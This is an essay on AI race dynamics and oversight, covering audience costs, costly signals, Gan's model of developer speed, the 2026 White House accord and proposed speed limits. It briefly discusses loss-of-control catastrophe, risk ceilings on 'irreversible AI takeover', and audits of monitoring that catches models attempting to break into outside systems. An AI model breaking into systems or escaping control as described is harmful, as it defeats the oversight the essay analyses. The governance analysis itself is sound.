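The most serious later challenge is to the data. Downes and Sechser found few real threats in records that include the collection Schultz used. If a state sends a patrol across a border and its neighbour does nothing, the records show a challenge that met no resistance, even though no one made a demand or gave in to one. Sechser built a separate collection, *Militarized Compellent Threats*, to study the use and effectiveness of threats that demand a change in the target's conduct.

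Even if the objection is right, targets in Schultz's data responded with force less often when the challenger was a democracy. But his explanation, that they believed the challenger's threat, is much weaker if challengers often made no threat.

### Is the cost of bluffing a constraint?

Schultz uses "constraint" to mean something that makes war itself less attractive. He classes audience costs, the penalties leaders face for bluffing, under information, because they don't change how attractive war is. They make threats more believable, since fewer of the leaders who make them would be willing to back down. His results can be confusing to read because people often describe these penalties as a way democratic institutions constrain leaders.

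However, an audience cost also changes what leaders do. In the example above, raising it from 0.75 to 0.85 turned a tenth of all challengers from bluffers into fighters, because backing down had become worse for them, although they liked war no better than before. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War* describes audience costs as a commitment device. It estimates that raising a country's audience costs would encourage it to start disputes in 81 per cent of the pairings studied. This fits Schultz's model, which predicts that higher audience costs make threats more common.

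A heavy penalty can make a developer's conduct predictable while leaving its intentions hidden. Opening the developer's records might reveal the intentions themselves. Both would count as information in Schultz's sense, because both let others predict what the developer will do. His test can't distinguish them, because both make targets less likely to resist.

So Schultz's result is weaker support than it first appears for an overseer that only publishes findings. Part of what he calls information is a penalty for going back on one's word, so the result doesn't establish that information works better than constraint. We can't tell from his data whether openness would have had the same effect without that penalty.

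### Why a promise of restraint is different

Schultz could separate the two accounts only because he was studying threats. A constraint that makes war less attractive to a government makes its threat to fight less believable. But a constraint that makes racing less attractive to a developer makes its promise not to race more believable. Revealing that the developer has no wish to race has the same effect. Both accounts therefore predict that the rival will be reassured, without the contrast that Schultz used to separate them.

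Promises of restraint may also be harder to believe than threats. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, finds that it is harder for states to look harmless than to look resolute. This is partly because a state that is willing to fight while it is weak will be even more willing once it is strong, so its threats become more believable as it rises, whereas a state that cooperates while it is weak may be doing so only because it has no choice. Yoder's example is China in the early 2000s, which mostly went along with the existing international order. American observers couldn't infer much from this, because a China that meant to overturn the order later would have behaved in the same way. It is similarly hard to infer a developer's intentions when it calls for a pause while behind in the race.

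Honest promises also tend to be riskier than honest threats. A leader who really will fight can safely stake his reputation on it because he won't back down, but a peaceful state that disarms becomes more vulnerable, including to states other than the one it wants to reassure. Honest states may therefore send only weak signals, which dishonest ones can easily copy. Likewise, a developer that sincerely wants to slow down may refuse to delay a training run alone because a third company would overtake it. A rival that sees the refusal can't tell whether the developer is afraid of falling behind or trying to get ahead.

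Domestic audiences are also less help. Yoder is among those who doubt that voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign rival, and cites experiments that found weaker audience costs for broken assurances than for empty threats, or none at all. But Patell and Guest cite a 2025 survey experiment by Takei, which concluded that audience costs can make assurances credible. The evidence is mixed, and all of it concerns states rather than AI developers.

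Yoder also notes that it is often unclear what a cooperative act is about. University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* reports that Anthropic held back its Mythos model because the model's ability to attack computer systems made a broad release irresponsible. Selected partners got access so they could strengthen their defences first. The decision is reasonable evidence that Anthropic takes the danger of such attacks seriously, but much weaker evidence about whether the company would slow its research, because a developer can withhold a model from customers while using it to build the next one.

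### An experiment that could separate the accounts

Both accounts expect oversight to reassure rivals, so a test has to vary the penalty and the disclosure separately. If oversight reassures rivals by constraining the developer, they should respond to the size of the penalty even when they know nothing about the developer's motives. If it reassures them by revealing what the developer intends, they should respond to what the overseer discloses even when the penalty stays the same. The design below was constructed for this test and does not come from a published study.

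Volunteers play in pairs, one as the developer and the other as the rival. The developer promises to hold back. The rival then chooses to hold back or race, and the developer sees that choice before making its own. The payoffs are those of the two-developer game, so both players get 3 if both hold back, and the rival gets −1 if it holds back and the developer races. If the rival races, the developer does better to race too, and the rival gets 1. The rival should therefore hold back only if it thinks the developer is more than 50 per cent likely to keep its promise.

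Two-thirds of the developers are tempted, meaning racing alone is worth 4 to them. The other third are cautious, and it is worth only 2 to them. A developer that races incurs a penalty of either 0.5 or 1.5, and the rival always knows the size of the penalty. The penalty applies only to the developer, because a penalty on the rival would change the rival's behaviour directly and reveal nothing about its trust. In half the pairs, an overseer also truthfully tells the rival whether the developer is tempted or cautious.

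If the players followed their payoffs exactly, the rivals would behave as follows:

| | Rival knows only the penalty | Rival also knows the developer's type |
|---|---|---|
| **Penalty of 0.5** | All race | Hold back only with cautious developers |
| **Penalty of 1.5** | All hold back | All hold back |

With the small penalty, a tempted developer still gains by breaking its promise (3.5 against 3), so it matters which type the rival is facing. With the large penalty, even a tempted developer does better by keeping its promise (3 against 2.5), so its type no longer matters. Disclosure is therefore valuable only when the penalty is too small to deter a tempted developer.

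The experiment tests whether real players behave this way. The most informative condition combines the large penalty with no disclosure. If rivals in that condition hold back about as often as those who also know the developer's type, the penalty is enough, which supports the constraint account. If many of them race unless they learn that the developer is cautious, then people want to know whom they are dealing with even when it shouldn't matter. That would support the information account and suggest that a regulator that imposes large fines but doesn't disclose what it knows about developers might not reassure anyone.

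The analysis would have to treat cautious and tempted developers separately, because disclosure can also destroy trust. If two-thirds of developers were cautious instead of one-third, every rival should risk holding back under the small penalty without disclosure. With disclosure, rivals facing a tempted developer should race. Disclosure would therefore make restraint less common, although fewer rivals would be betrayed.

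Existing studies only partly answer this question. Schultz measured how the other side responds, which is the right outcome, but he compared whole political systems in which penalties and openness vary together. Experiments on audience costs vary what a leader promises and does, but they mostly measure whether the leader's own public would punish him, not whether a rival would feel safe. Ideally, the missing evidence would come from a natural experiment, such as a regulator raising its maximum fine without changing what it publishes, or publishing reports it used to keep private without changing its fines. Even then, the effects of penalties and openness would be hard to separate, because an inspector who can see more is more likely to catch a breach, which raises the expected penalty even if the fine stays the same.

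### What a costly signal can reveal

The argument that an overseer reveals what developers intend doesn't depend on Schultz. In *Decoding Intentions* (2023), published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner argue that governments and AI companies can show what they intend through actions that would be hard to fake. They use four kinds of costly signal from Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*. These differ in when the sender bears the loss and in whether that loss depends on what the sender does later.

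| Kind of signal | When the sender pays | Example from *Decoding Intentions* |
|---|---|---|
| **Tying hands** | Later, and only if it breaks its word | A public commitment to test AI models |
| **Sunk cost** | At the start, whatever it does later | Licensing and registration requirements |
| **Installment cost** | Over time, whatever it does later | Continuing verification of AI systems |
| **Reducible cost** | At the start, but it can earn some back | Investment in models that people can interpret |

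Counting licensing as a sunk cost is questionable. Applying for a licence takes time and money whatever the developer does afterwards, but an authority can also withdraw the licence if the developer breaks its conditions. That loss, like a fine, depends on the developer's conduct. A licence that every developer must hold could be a strong constraint, but it reveals little about developers' intentions, because reluctant developers have to apply too.

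*Decoding Intentions* warns that companies may think about costs differently from governments, or from companies in other countries, so a sacrifice that seems large in San Francisco may not look like one in Beijing. Openness can also conflict with privacy and security. The report still maintains that signals are necessary, and recommends that officials rehearse them in exercises with allies and competitors. This is sensible, because rivals that misread each other may race out of fear alone, and even a noisy signal might help them.

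*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) approaches the problem from the perspective of developers that want to show good intentions. It covers how hard a signal is to fake, how its meaning depends on context, and how that meaning changes once people have an incentive to exploit it. If investors begin to reward companies for hosting outside evaluators, companies with no interest in safety will host them too, and hosting will no longer distinguish the careful companies.

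Patell and Guest are less optimistic about signals when the prize is very large. They distinguish two ways a state can make a commitment credible. It can convey information, by showing that it wouldn't want to abuse its power, or it can shape the choice space, by making abuse unrewarding or impossible. They observe that if conveying information were enough, the danger of conflict would vanish once each side fully understood the other's motives and capabilities.

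In their model, one state is about to gain a decisive advantage through AI, and another must decide whether to attack first. The leading state is either restrained or aggressive, and only it knows which. It can accept a penalty that applies if it later exploits its advantage. If the penalty is at least as large as the aggressive type's gain, both types accept it, neither exploits the advantage, and the other state doesn't attack. Game theorists call this a pooling equilibrium, because the two types behave identically. The other state is safe but has learned nothing about the leader's intentions. This is a pure case of the constraint account, and it corresponds to the bottom row of the proposed experiment.

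In the basic version of the model, no penalty can separate the two types. An aggressive state would always copy the restrained one, since it too wants to avoid an attack and can decide later whether to keep its word. Sunk costs work even less well, because the aggressive type has more to gain from being left alone, so any cost high enough to deter it would deter the restrained type first. On this reasoning, *Decoding Intentions* overstates the value of sunk costs, at least when a decisive advantage is at stake. For smaller prizes, an aggressive state might not find it worthwhile to bear such a high cost to appear restrained, and the older argument for sunk costs could still hold.

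In one case, however, a state's response to a proposed penalty can reveal its intentions. An aggressive state may refuse a sufficiently heavy penalty that a restrained state would accept, if it thinks that leaving its advantage unused would be even worse than fighting now. Its refusal would then show that it is aggressive. Something similar might hold for companies. Accepting oversight proves little about a developer when everyone has reason to accept, but refusing a penalty that would apply only if it raced is harder to explain innocently. A developer might still have a good reason to refuse, such as an overseer that makes mistakes or a rival that faces no penalty.

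### When today's intentions are not enough

Patell and Guest identify two problems that make restraint hard to guarantee in advance. One, which they call the power shift, is that the reward for breaking a commitment may come to exceed the penalty. For example, a company's next model might earn more in a month than the company had put at risk.

Patell and Guest's proposals for dealing with this are speculative, but they show what a penalty would need to look like. One is to put AI chips in a country over which their owner has little control. The owner could go on using them remotely, which makes the arrangement less painful than locking up money, but the host could seize or destroy them if the owner broke its commitment. The chips could stay there indefinitely, so the owner couldn't wait to get them back and then cheat. Patell and Guest also suggest that the amount at stake could rise as the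 economy grows. An aggressive owner might still take the chips back by force, although this is more of a worry with a government than with a company.

The other problem, the type shift, is that intentions can change. A state that is restrained now may turn aggressive by the time it gains its advantage, and then exploit that advantage. In the model, the other state refrains from attacking only if the probability of this is no larger than the loss from conflict divided by the loss from being overrun. If being overrun is ten times as bad as conflict, the other state will tolerate a risk of up to 10 per cent.

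A change of leadership is a serious difficulty for an overseer that works only by disclosure. Even if it correctly reported that a developer intends to hold back, and a rival believed the report, the rival might still race because it didn't trust whoever would be in charge next year. A penalty works better here because it would apply to the new leaders too. It would fail only if they stood to gain more from racing than they would lose from the penalty, and Patell and Guest's point about power is that they well might.

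The 10 per cent threshold also offers some hope, because a rival needs only enough confidence in a developer's good faith to decide that racing isn't worth the risk. Patell and Guest note that real governments are unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the United States will get one and whether it would abuse it, so modest reassurance might be enough to keep them from attacking. Governments might also need that reassurance only until they catch up. A rival AI developer has similar doubts about whether racing ahead would bring the leader a lasting benefit. Reports on a developer's intentions could therefore help, if the overseer issues them often enough for rivals to notice a change while they can still respond.

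## Is it enough to audit safety, or must oversight also limit speed?

An overseer can check how carefully a developer works and still leave it free to go as fast as it likes. The largest American companies agreed to roughly this in September 2026, when they signed an accord at the White House that committed them to outside audits but included no terms on pace. Whether audits are enough depends on why developers race. If they race because they overlook dangers, an auditor who points out the dangers might slow them down. But if they race because being first brings an advantage, they have as much reason to hurry as before, even with excellent audits.

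The economist Li Gan tries to estimate the size of these motives in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (November 2026). Gan asks how fast competing developers would go if each decided for itself, and how fast they would go under a common rule that limits them all.

### What is a month of delay worth?

The model covers the period from when AI can do the work of machine learning engineers to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three developers start level, and each one's computing power ("compute") doubles every six months regardless of its choices. Each developer chooses a fixed share of its compute for capability research, devotes another 5 per cent to safety research, and uses the rest to serve customers.

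The danger is a catastrophe in which people lose control of an AI system and all three companies lose their entire value. This risk grows as systems become more capable and shrinks as safety researchers learn more. In Gan's baseline, a year of safety research at the normal rate cuts the risk at every later stage by nearly two-thirds. A developer that slows down therefore knows more about safety when it reaches each dangerous stage, although it also spends longer there.

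The value of a month of delay is the net effect of these two things. Gan measures it by the change in cumulative hazard, which is the monthly risk added up over the whole period. At full speed the cumulative hazard is 1.39, which corresponds to a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. If one more month of delay would lower the hazard by 0.083, that month is worth 8.3 per cent. If all three developers waited the extra month, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 73 per cent.

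A month's delay costs developers little if a common rule applies to all three. They all arrive a month later, so none overtakes another, and the only cost in the model is that they get their money later. Gan sets this cost, the discount rate r, at 0.25 per cent a month. Together, the three companies should accept any month of delay worth at least r.

A developer that delays for a month on its own loses more, and reduces the danger less, than if all its rivals delayed too. Suppose that each of three companies will be worth 1 if there is no catastrophe, and that the one that becomes the commercial leader gains a further 3. If they are equally likely to win, each expects 2. Gan assumes that a month's head start improves a developer's odds against each rival by about 8 per cent. Falling a month behind therefore lowers a developer's chance of winning from 33.3 to about 31.7 per cent, a loss of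 0.05, or 2.5 per cent of its expected value. The wait itself takes another 0.25 per cent, bringing the total loss to 2.75 per cent. But the delay makes only the developer's own systems safer, and those account for a third of the danger. A month's delay by all three would therefore have to be worth three times 2.75 per cent, or about 8.3 per cent, before one developer would wait alone.

For any number of developers, N, the condition for accepting a month of delay is that its value is at least

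Nr + k(N − 1)p

where k is how much an early arrival improves the odds of winning and p is the prize's share of everything the industry stands to gain. In the example, k is 7.5 per cent a month and p is one half, because the prize is 3 out of a total of 6. The first term is then 3 × 0.25, or 0.75 per cent, and the second is 7.5 × 2 × 0.5, or 7.5 per cent.

So a month of delay worth 5 per cent, for example, would clearly benefit the industry at 0.25, but no developer would delay alone. An overseer that could impose the delay on all of them would leave each better off by its own estimate.

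### How fast would three developers go?

Gan's main results are as follows.

| | Compute spent on capability research | Months between the milestones | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Three developers race** | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| **Arriving early wins no prize** | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| **Common rule** | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
| **Common rule, with at most 12 months' delay** | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |

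The common rule that cuts the risk to 6 per cent would nearly halt capability research. The research still finishes in under six years only because the model assumes that compute keeps doubling. By the end, each developer would have nearly 3,000 times as much compute as at the start, so even 0.06 per cent of it would exceed the developer's entire starting compute. It is hard to imagine a government holding the industry to this rule for almost six years. The rule in the last row, which leaves the chance of catastrophe near one half, is probably closer to what is politically feasible.

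Gan also tries requiring more safety work without limiting speed. Every developer must spend 25 per cent of its compute on safety, five times as much as before. Because this makes racing less dangerous, the developers race harder and put all of the remaining 75 per cent into capability research. The risk falls only to 53.6 per cent. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, it would be 4.1 per cent.

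The extra speed explains only part of that gap. A rough interpolation between Gan's results suggests that if the developers had stayed at 50 per cent research, the risk would have been about 46 per cent. On that estimate, speeding up cancelled about a quarter of the gain, and most of the remaining danger was there because the developers were already racing. Real developers may not be able to speed up that much, since the model leaves no compute for customers and real companies need revenue. A fall of 21 percentage points in the chance of catastrophe would also be a remarkable achievement for any safety policy, and is disappointing only compared with what the model predicts from slowing down.

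Restraint by one developer reduces risk less than a rule for all. If one of the three cuts its capability research to 0.06 per cent, its rivals cut theirs only from 50 to 35 per cent. The risk falls to 57 per cent, about a quarter of the reduction that a common rule at the same share would bring. By Gan's formulas, the restrained developer would arrive about four years after its rivals, and its chance of winning the prize would fall from a third to about 1 per cent.

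The rivals slow down a little because each now has about an even chance of winning, and a developer that already expects to win gains proportionally less from another month's lead. But if the prize were smaller relative to the companies' other value, modest restraint would make the rivals speed up. Anthropic's six-week postponement of its next training run is a much smaller sacrifice than the one in the model, but its effect on its rivals is similarly uncertain.

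Adding competitors makes the race worse. In Gan's model, two developers would put 11 per cent of their compute into capability research and run a 53 per cent risk of catastrophe, while four or five would put in 95 per cent and run an 81 per cent risk. Each newcomer gives the others one more rival to take the prize from and leaves each developer responsible for a smaller part of the danger. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn reach a similar conclusion in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026). Gan gives every newcomer its own compute, whereas they divide a fixed pool of resources among the competitors and find that a more fragmented industry shifts those resources toward speed.

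Gan's version depends on whether each newcomer adds its own danger or takes a share of a fixed total. If each adds its own, every developer may slow down as the field grows, but the total risk still rises in all the cases Gan calculates, which go up to five developers. These results don't show that governments should let the companies merge, because the model has no prices and so omits how much more customers would pay with fewer suppliers. They do suggest that a speed limit should apply to every serious competitor, including companies that join the race later.

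### What if the danger is smaller?

These numbers describe a scenario and are not Gan's estimates. The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from a worked example in *How to pace the US frontier*, an August 2026 proposal by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. Gan also assumes that racing developers spend half their compute on capability research, then works out how much they would have to value arriving early to choose that despite the danger in the scenario. The paper therefore can't establish that developers race for the prize.

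If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent, the case for a common rule is weaker but doesn't disappear. A racing developer accepts a month of delay if it is worth at least 1.7 per cent, which is about 7 times the common rule's threshold instead of 33 times. The common rule lowers the risk from 25 to 3.8 per cent, a reduction of 21 percentage points instead of 69.

The prize for arriving early also explains less of the race when the risk is low. Removing it closes 91 per cent of the gap between racing and a common rule in the high-risk case, but 69 per cent in the low-risk case. These shares are this large only because the prize is removed first. If each developer already had to bear the full danger that its own research adds, removing the prize would close only 39 per cent of the gap in the high-risk case and 20 per cent in the low-risk case. Averaged over both orders, the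 prize accounts for 65 per cent of the gap when the risk is high and 44 per cent when it is low. At the lower risk, the prize therefore matters slightly less than each developer's disregard for most of the danger it creates for the others.

The calibration fails if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12 per cent. Developers would then spend more than half their compute on capability research even if arriving early won them nothing. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the risk below that threshold, at 5 to 10 per cent, though the surveys didn't ask about a race at full speed, so the comparable figure should be higher. A common rule would still be slower than the race. At a 10 per cent risk, a month of delay is worth 0.63 per cent when developers spend half their compute on capability research, which is more than the 0.25 per cent the industry as a whole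 would give up for it. But someone who shares the median researcher's view should expect much less from a speed limit than the headline results suggest.

Gan lists other limits of the model. Developers choose a pace only once, so they can't speed up when a rival gets close. The model leaves out the revenue they earn along the way, the benefits to customers, and the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else. Counting that harm would make slowing down more worthwhile. The model also assumes that developers obey the common rule, although one that secretly sped up would still gain by it.

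### What does the White House accord require?

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It commits each company to four layers of checks, described in the National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*. Internal controls monitor what the models can do and whether they behave as intended, with particular attention to hacking and to biological and chemical threats. An internal team makes sure the controls work. An independent outside auditor or evaluator then checks the controls again, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure problems are fixed. The companies also agree to meet regularly to develop standards.

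The accord is voluntary and sets no limit on how fast the companies develop AI. Trump called it "morally binding", but it imposes no penalties and puts no agency in charge of compliance. It doesn't name the auditors or specify in detail what they must test, and Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that there is no common government-appointed auditor. According to Gan, the companies don't have to publish the results. The text says it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time.

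An auditor under this accord checks whether a company's controls work as intended. If a company doubled the compute it uses for capability research, and its monitoring still caught every attempt by a model to break into an outside system, the auditor could truthfully report no problems.

In Gan's model, the accord therefore does nothing to slow the race. Each developer will still wait only if a month of delay is worth at least 8.3 per cent. The audits can lower the risk only by getting developers to do more or better safety research, and Gan uses the 25 per cent safety share to indicate how far that could go. That figure is generous to the accord, which sets no safety share. But the model doesn't count the benefit of the monitoring itself, such as when an auditor makes the world safer by finding a hole in a company's defences before an AI model gets through it.

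Most of what has followed extends the same approach. On 4 October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials, which is to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. The law firm Crowell & Moring's briefing *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that Congress is considering a FRONTIER Act that contains many of the accord's principles. Other bills would require evaluations before release or create ways to shut down dangerous systems, but none had become law as of late November, according to Tam's *United States*. Some states have gone further than Washington. Illinois, for example, will require annual independent audits from 2028, but none of the state laws Tam describes limits the pace of research.

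But the federal government has already held up some releases. An executive order in June called for a framework under which developers would give officials access to new models for up to 30 days before release. In the weeks that followed, an export control order shut down Anthropic's most advanced models for 19 days, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to selected users for two weeks. De Mooy (2026) objects in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that the government did this without published criteria. Even with good criteria, a waiting period before release would do little to slow the race. If every developer waits the same 30 days, they still reach the market in the same order, so each gains as much from hurrying as before. They can also continue their research while they wait.

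### The case for starting with audits

Supporters of the accord don't generally claim that it will slow anyone down, and some would count that in its favour. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) deny that safer AI has to mean slower AI. They want governments to avoid overregulating now and to build the ability to regulate well later, if regulation clearly becomes necessary. Dean Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, thinks private bodies can do much of the work of verifying safety claims (*No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*). He argues that no single licensing body could handle all the risks of such a general technology, and that having one would concentrate too much power and attract political pressure.

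The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* supports the accord on the grounds that a company can adapt its controls as the technology changes and that an expert auditor may find a flaw before it does harm. It adds that the Federal Trade Commission might be able to punish a company that breaks its promises, because they are public. It also welcomes the companies' freedom to choose their own auditors, but this is the weakest part of the argument, since a company can choose a lenient auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the AI auditors, though she has an interest in the answer as head of a firm that sells accredited AI audits.

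A better argument for the accord as a first step is that checking a developer's speed takes much the same access as checking its safety. An auditor who can see how a company monitors its models during training is well placed to find out how much compute each project used. If Congress later set a limit, the auditors would already be inside the companies and know how they work, which would save time. The AI Futures Project likewise wants companies and the government to negotiate auditors' access in advance. But the argument depends on how the companies interpret the accord. If they let auditors see only the safety controls, the auditors will learn little about speed, and the accord may still persuade legislators that the problem is being dealt with.

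### What could a limit on speed look like?

The AI Futures Project published its proposal a week after more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the American government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development. The proposal sets out four options, which the government could introduce mostly in order of difficulty.

The simplest way to limit speed is a temporary pause. Companies would have to use all their compute to serve outside customers, which would leave none for training new models. AI Futures Project staff see this as a stopgap until there is a way to resume training safely.

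Alternatively, the government could fix how companies divide their compute. For example, it could require at least 70 per cent to go to outside customers and at least 25 per cent to safety research, leaving at most 5 per cent for making models more capable. Auditors with extensive access would check the split, but they would struggle to tell safety research from capability research because most projects involve both. The proposal would therefore require companies to publish the code and results of their safety work, with limited exceptions. A company that disguised capability research as safety research would then fund all of it but share the benefit with its competitors.

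Gan finds that publication could in principle replace a speed limit. If every developer published all its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each would voluntarily slow to the pace the common rule sets. In practice, developers publish late and withhold a good deal, and foreign rivals can read what they publish.

Gan's results also give a rough idea of what a cap on compute might achieve. If every developer may spend only 5 per cent of its compute on capability research, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 40 per cent, and by Gan's formula the period between the milestones lasts about 33 months instead of 18. With a 10 per cent cap, the risk is 52 per cent and the period lasts about 28 months. The AI Futures Project assumes that its safety research would advance capabilities about as much as another 5 per cent of compute, so the 10 per cent cap may be the fairer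 comparison, although the extra safety research would reduce the risk further.

Instead of dividing up compute, the government could restrict which models companies use in their research. The proposal would allow only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait is a small version of this. The restriction would matter most if AI were rapidly speeding up AI research and would be a small burden if it weren't, so it might appeal to people who doubt that such acceleration is coming.

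The most ambitious option is a ceiling on risk. Each company would have to make a safety case, a reasoned argument that its systems and plans are safe enough, to several independent assessors with the same access as employees. The assessors would estimate the risk of an irreversible AI takeover over the coming period, and the government might forbid a company to exceed, say, 1 per cent a month. In the proposal's worked example, this cuts the total risk from 75 to about 40 per cent, which is still enormous, as the proposal states. Three companies that each ran a 1 per cent risk every month would reach a combined risk of 40 per cent in about 17 months. Gan's model does not independently support the 40 per cent figure, because Gan used it to set how quickly safety research reduces the danger.

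A risk ceiling has two advantages over a constant cap on compute. It slows developers when the danger is greatest, whereas a constant cap gains most of its extra time early on, when systems are still fairly weak. It also rewards a company for choosing a safer but less efficient design. But risk estimates depend partly on judgement. Companies will press assessors to adopt their view, and a hostile government could use the estimates to punish a company it disliked.

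For rivals who don't trust each other, a cruder limit on compute for capability research may well be better than a limit on estimated risk. A company can understand a report that its competitor spent 5 per cent of its compute on capability research, and an auditor who falsified the figure could be caught. To accept a report that the competitor's risk was 0.9 per cent this month, the company must trust the assessors' judgement as well as their honesty.

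### Cost, lost benefits and foreign rivals

A speed limit would cost companies the profits from better models, but they could keep selling the ones they have. If they had to reserve 70 per cent of their compute for customers, they might even sell more. The greater loss would probably fall on everyone who stood to benefit from more capable AI. Under Gan's common rule, the most advanced systems would arrive more than four years later than in a race, and so would any medical treatment that depended on them. How much delay is worthwhile depends mainly on the danger. If racing carried a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe, a four-year delay would be easy to justify. At 5 per cent it would be much harder to justify, and a few months of well-timed delay might be more sensible.

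If the United States slows its own companies while Chinese developers carry on, a rule that applies to every American company is still unilateral restraint by the United States. The AI Futures Project estimates the American lead at about four to eight months. It thinks Chinese companies would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped, because much of their progress comes from training on the output of American models and using American algorithms. The United States could therefore slow down for a while and speed up again if China came close to taking the lead. American companies are also poor at protecting their models from foreign spies, and spending the time on better security might leave them further ahead.

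This is a reasonable answer, but it limits what a purely domestic rule can be expected to do. If the available delay is about a year, Gan's model gives a 47 per cent chance of catastrophe, not 6 per cent. That one-year estimate comes from people who favour slowing down, and the United States would have to notice in time that its lead was running out. A longer delay would need other countries to take part. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that an international agency certify each country's regulation of advanced AI, and that countries without certified regulation be barred from importing advanced chips.

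### Why can't the companies set the limit themselves?

Competition law protects customers from rivals who agree not to compete, and AI developers compete largely by releasing better models. If they agreed to delay those releases, customers would be worse off, much as they would if manufacturers agreed to produce less. The developers might have good motives, but a court would find it hard to tell, because an agreement to slow down would also save them money, prolong sales of their existing models and perhaps keep newcomers behind them.

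In Europe, the main obstacle to a pact to slow down is Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which prohibits agreements that restrict competition. In *Pacing Frontier AI Models*, Huijts distinguishes cooperation on safety from coordination meant to limit output or protect established companies. Carefully structured talks about common safety standards may be lawful if they don't keep other companies from entering the market or growing. In the United States, Gan cites Justice Department guidance that applies a "rule of reason" to qualifying research ventures and standard-setting, which means weighing their benefits against the harm to competition instead of condemning them outright. It isn't clear that a pact to slow down would qualify.

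Crowell & Moring report that plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development, and warn that the regular meetings promised in the accord may raise similar concerns. The companies' lawyers will presumably tell them to discuss safety controls at those meetings but not speed. If Gan is right about what drives the race, an agreement on speed would do the most good, and competition law discourages it.

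A public authority changes this because developers that obey the same legal limit don't have to make any agreement with each other. The limit also binds companies that would have refused to sign a pact and companies that enter the market later. An authority can weigh the interests of customers and the public, which the companies have no mandate to do, and it can penalize violations. OpenAI itself says in *a blueprint for a federal framework* that decisions about the pace of AI should go through democratic processes and not be left to any one lab. This position is convenient for OpenAI, which can keep racing until legislation arrives, but it seems right about who should decide.

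An authority would need clear legal powers and enough staff. *Governing AI R&D* (2025) considers rules that would require official approval for dangerous AI research in the United States, and finds that the largest obstacle is the law on how agencies make rules. If the government tried to classify such research as secret instead, it would face the strict tests that American courts apply to prior restraints, which are orders that block speech before it is published. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) identifies a weakness in one proposed federal framework, under which a government evaluator would have to examine each new model before release but couldn't block it. If the evaluator missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead with the release.

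## Can restraint last when rivals cannot see each other's progress?

Developers that expect to deal with each other again can hold each other to a promise, but only if each can tell when the other cheats. A legal limit on the speed of AI development also depends on detection, since an authority can't punish a breach it doesn't know about. Outsiders can most easily see a developer's released products, which may be months behind its best model. Whether restraint can survive that delay depends on how dangerous the race is and what anyone can still do once a breach is discovered.

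### How much danger makes firms slow down?

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, models two firms that can change how fast they develop AI at any moment, from a full stop (0) to racing (1). Safety research advances at a steady speed between the two. Disaster is impossible while the more capable firm stays within what safety research can handle. Once that firm goes further, a disaster can happen, and it would permanently end both firms' profits. A firm earns more as its own models improve and less as its rival's do.

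A firm that moves exactly as fast as safety research is "pacing". In one of the paper's examples, safety research moves at half of full speed. If only one firm races instead of pacing, its profits grow faster by 1 per unit of time. If both race, each gains only 0.5, because each also suffers from the other's progress. Whether restraint can last depends on how these two numbers compare with the average risk of disaster per unit of time during a race.

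If the risk is below 0.5, the firms race. Each gains more from faster growth than it loses from the danger, so neither would sign a contract to limit their pace, even if a court would enforce it.

If the risk is between 0.5 and 1, both firms prefer joint pacing, but a race also sustains itself because a firm gains little by slowing down while its rival races. At a risk of 0.9, joint pacing from a level start is worth 0.40 times a firm's current rate of profit to each firm, and a race is worth 0.34 times that rate. In the paper's illustration, a firm with a small lead paces until its rival catches up and then races again. This is worth 0.3396 to the firm, compared with 0.3448 for racing from the start, because it gave up its lead for a short period of safety.

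If the risk is above 1, a firm with a lead is better off slowing down for a while, even if its rival never does. The leader alone determines how dangerous the most advanced system is, so the leader's restraint makes both firms safer until the rival catches up.

The paper doesn't estimate which case describes AI. It also counts only the firms' own lost profits, so the firms may race even when the public would find the risk appalling.

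### Progress that rivals see late

When each firm can see the other's progress immediately, the threat to race forever after any breach can sustain restraint at moderate risk. The threat is weaker if a firm can hide a new model until release. The firm can then speed up in secret and build a lead until the release, and the rival's response won't take that lead away.

Suppose the risk is a constant 0.9 and the other numbers stay the same. By the paper's formulas, keeping to the agreement is worth 0.400, while cheating is worth 0.345 if the rival notices at once and 0.417 if it never notices. Restraint therefore lasts only if the rival notices within about 0.61 of the model's units of time. At a risk of 0.6, that limit falls to 0.09, about a seventh as long. Firms that are less afraid of a disaster therefore need to learn about each other's progress much sooner, though the model's units don't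 translate into months.

Outside this middle range, the delay doesn't affect whether pacing can last. Below 0.5, the firms prefer to race however much they can see. Above 1, a firm does worse by cheating even if its rival never finds out, because the extra danger to itself outweighs the extra profit. Openness therefore helps when firms are worried enough to want mutual restraint but not enough to hold back when their rivals can't see them.

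One assumption in the model is that a hidden system brings neither profit nor danger until its release. In practice, a developer can use an unreleased system to speed up its research, which makes cheating more attractive. The risk that the system could do harm inside the company makes it less so.

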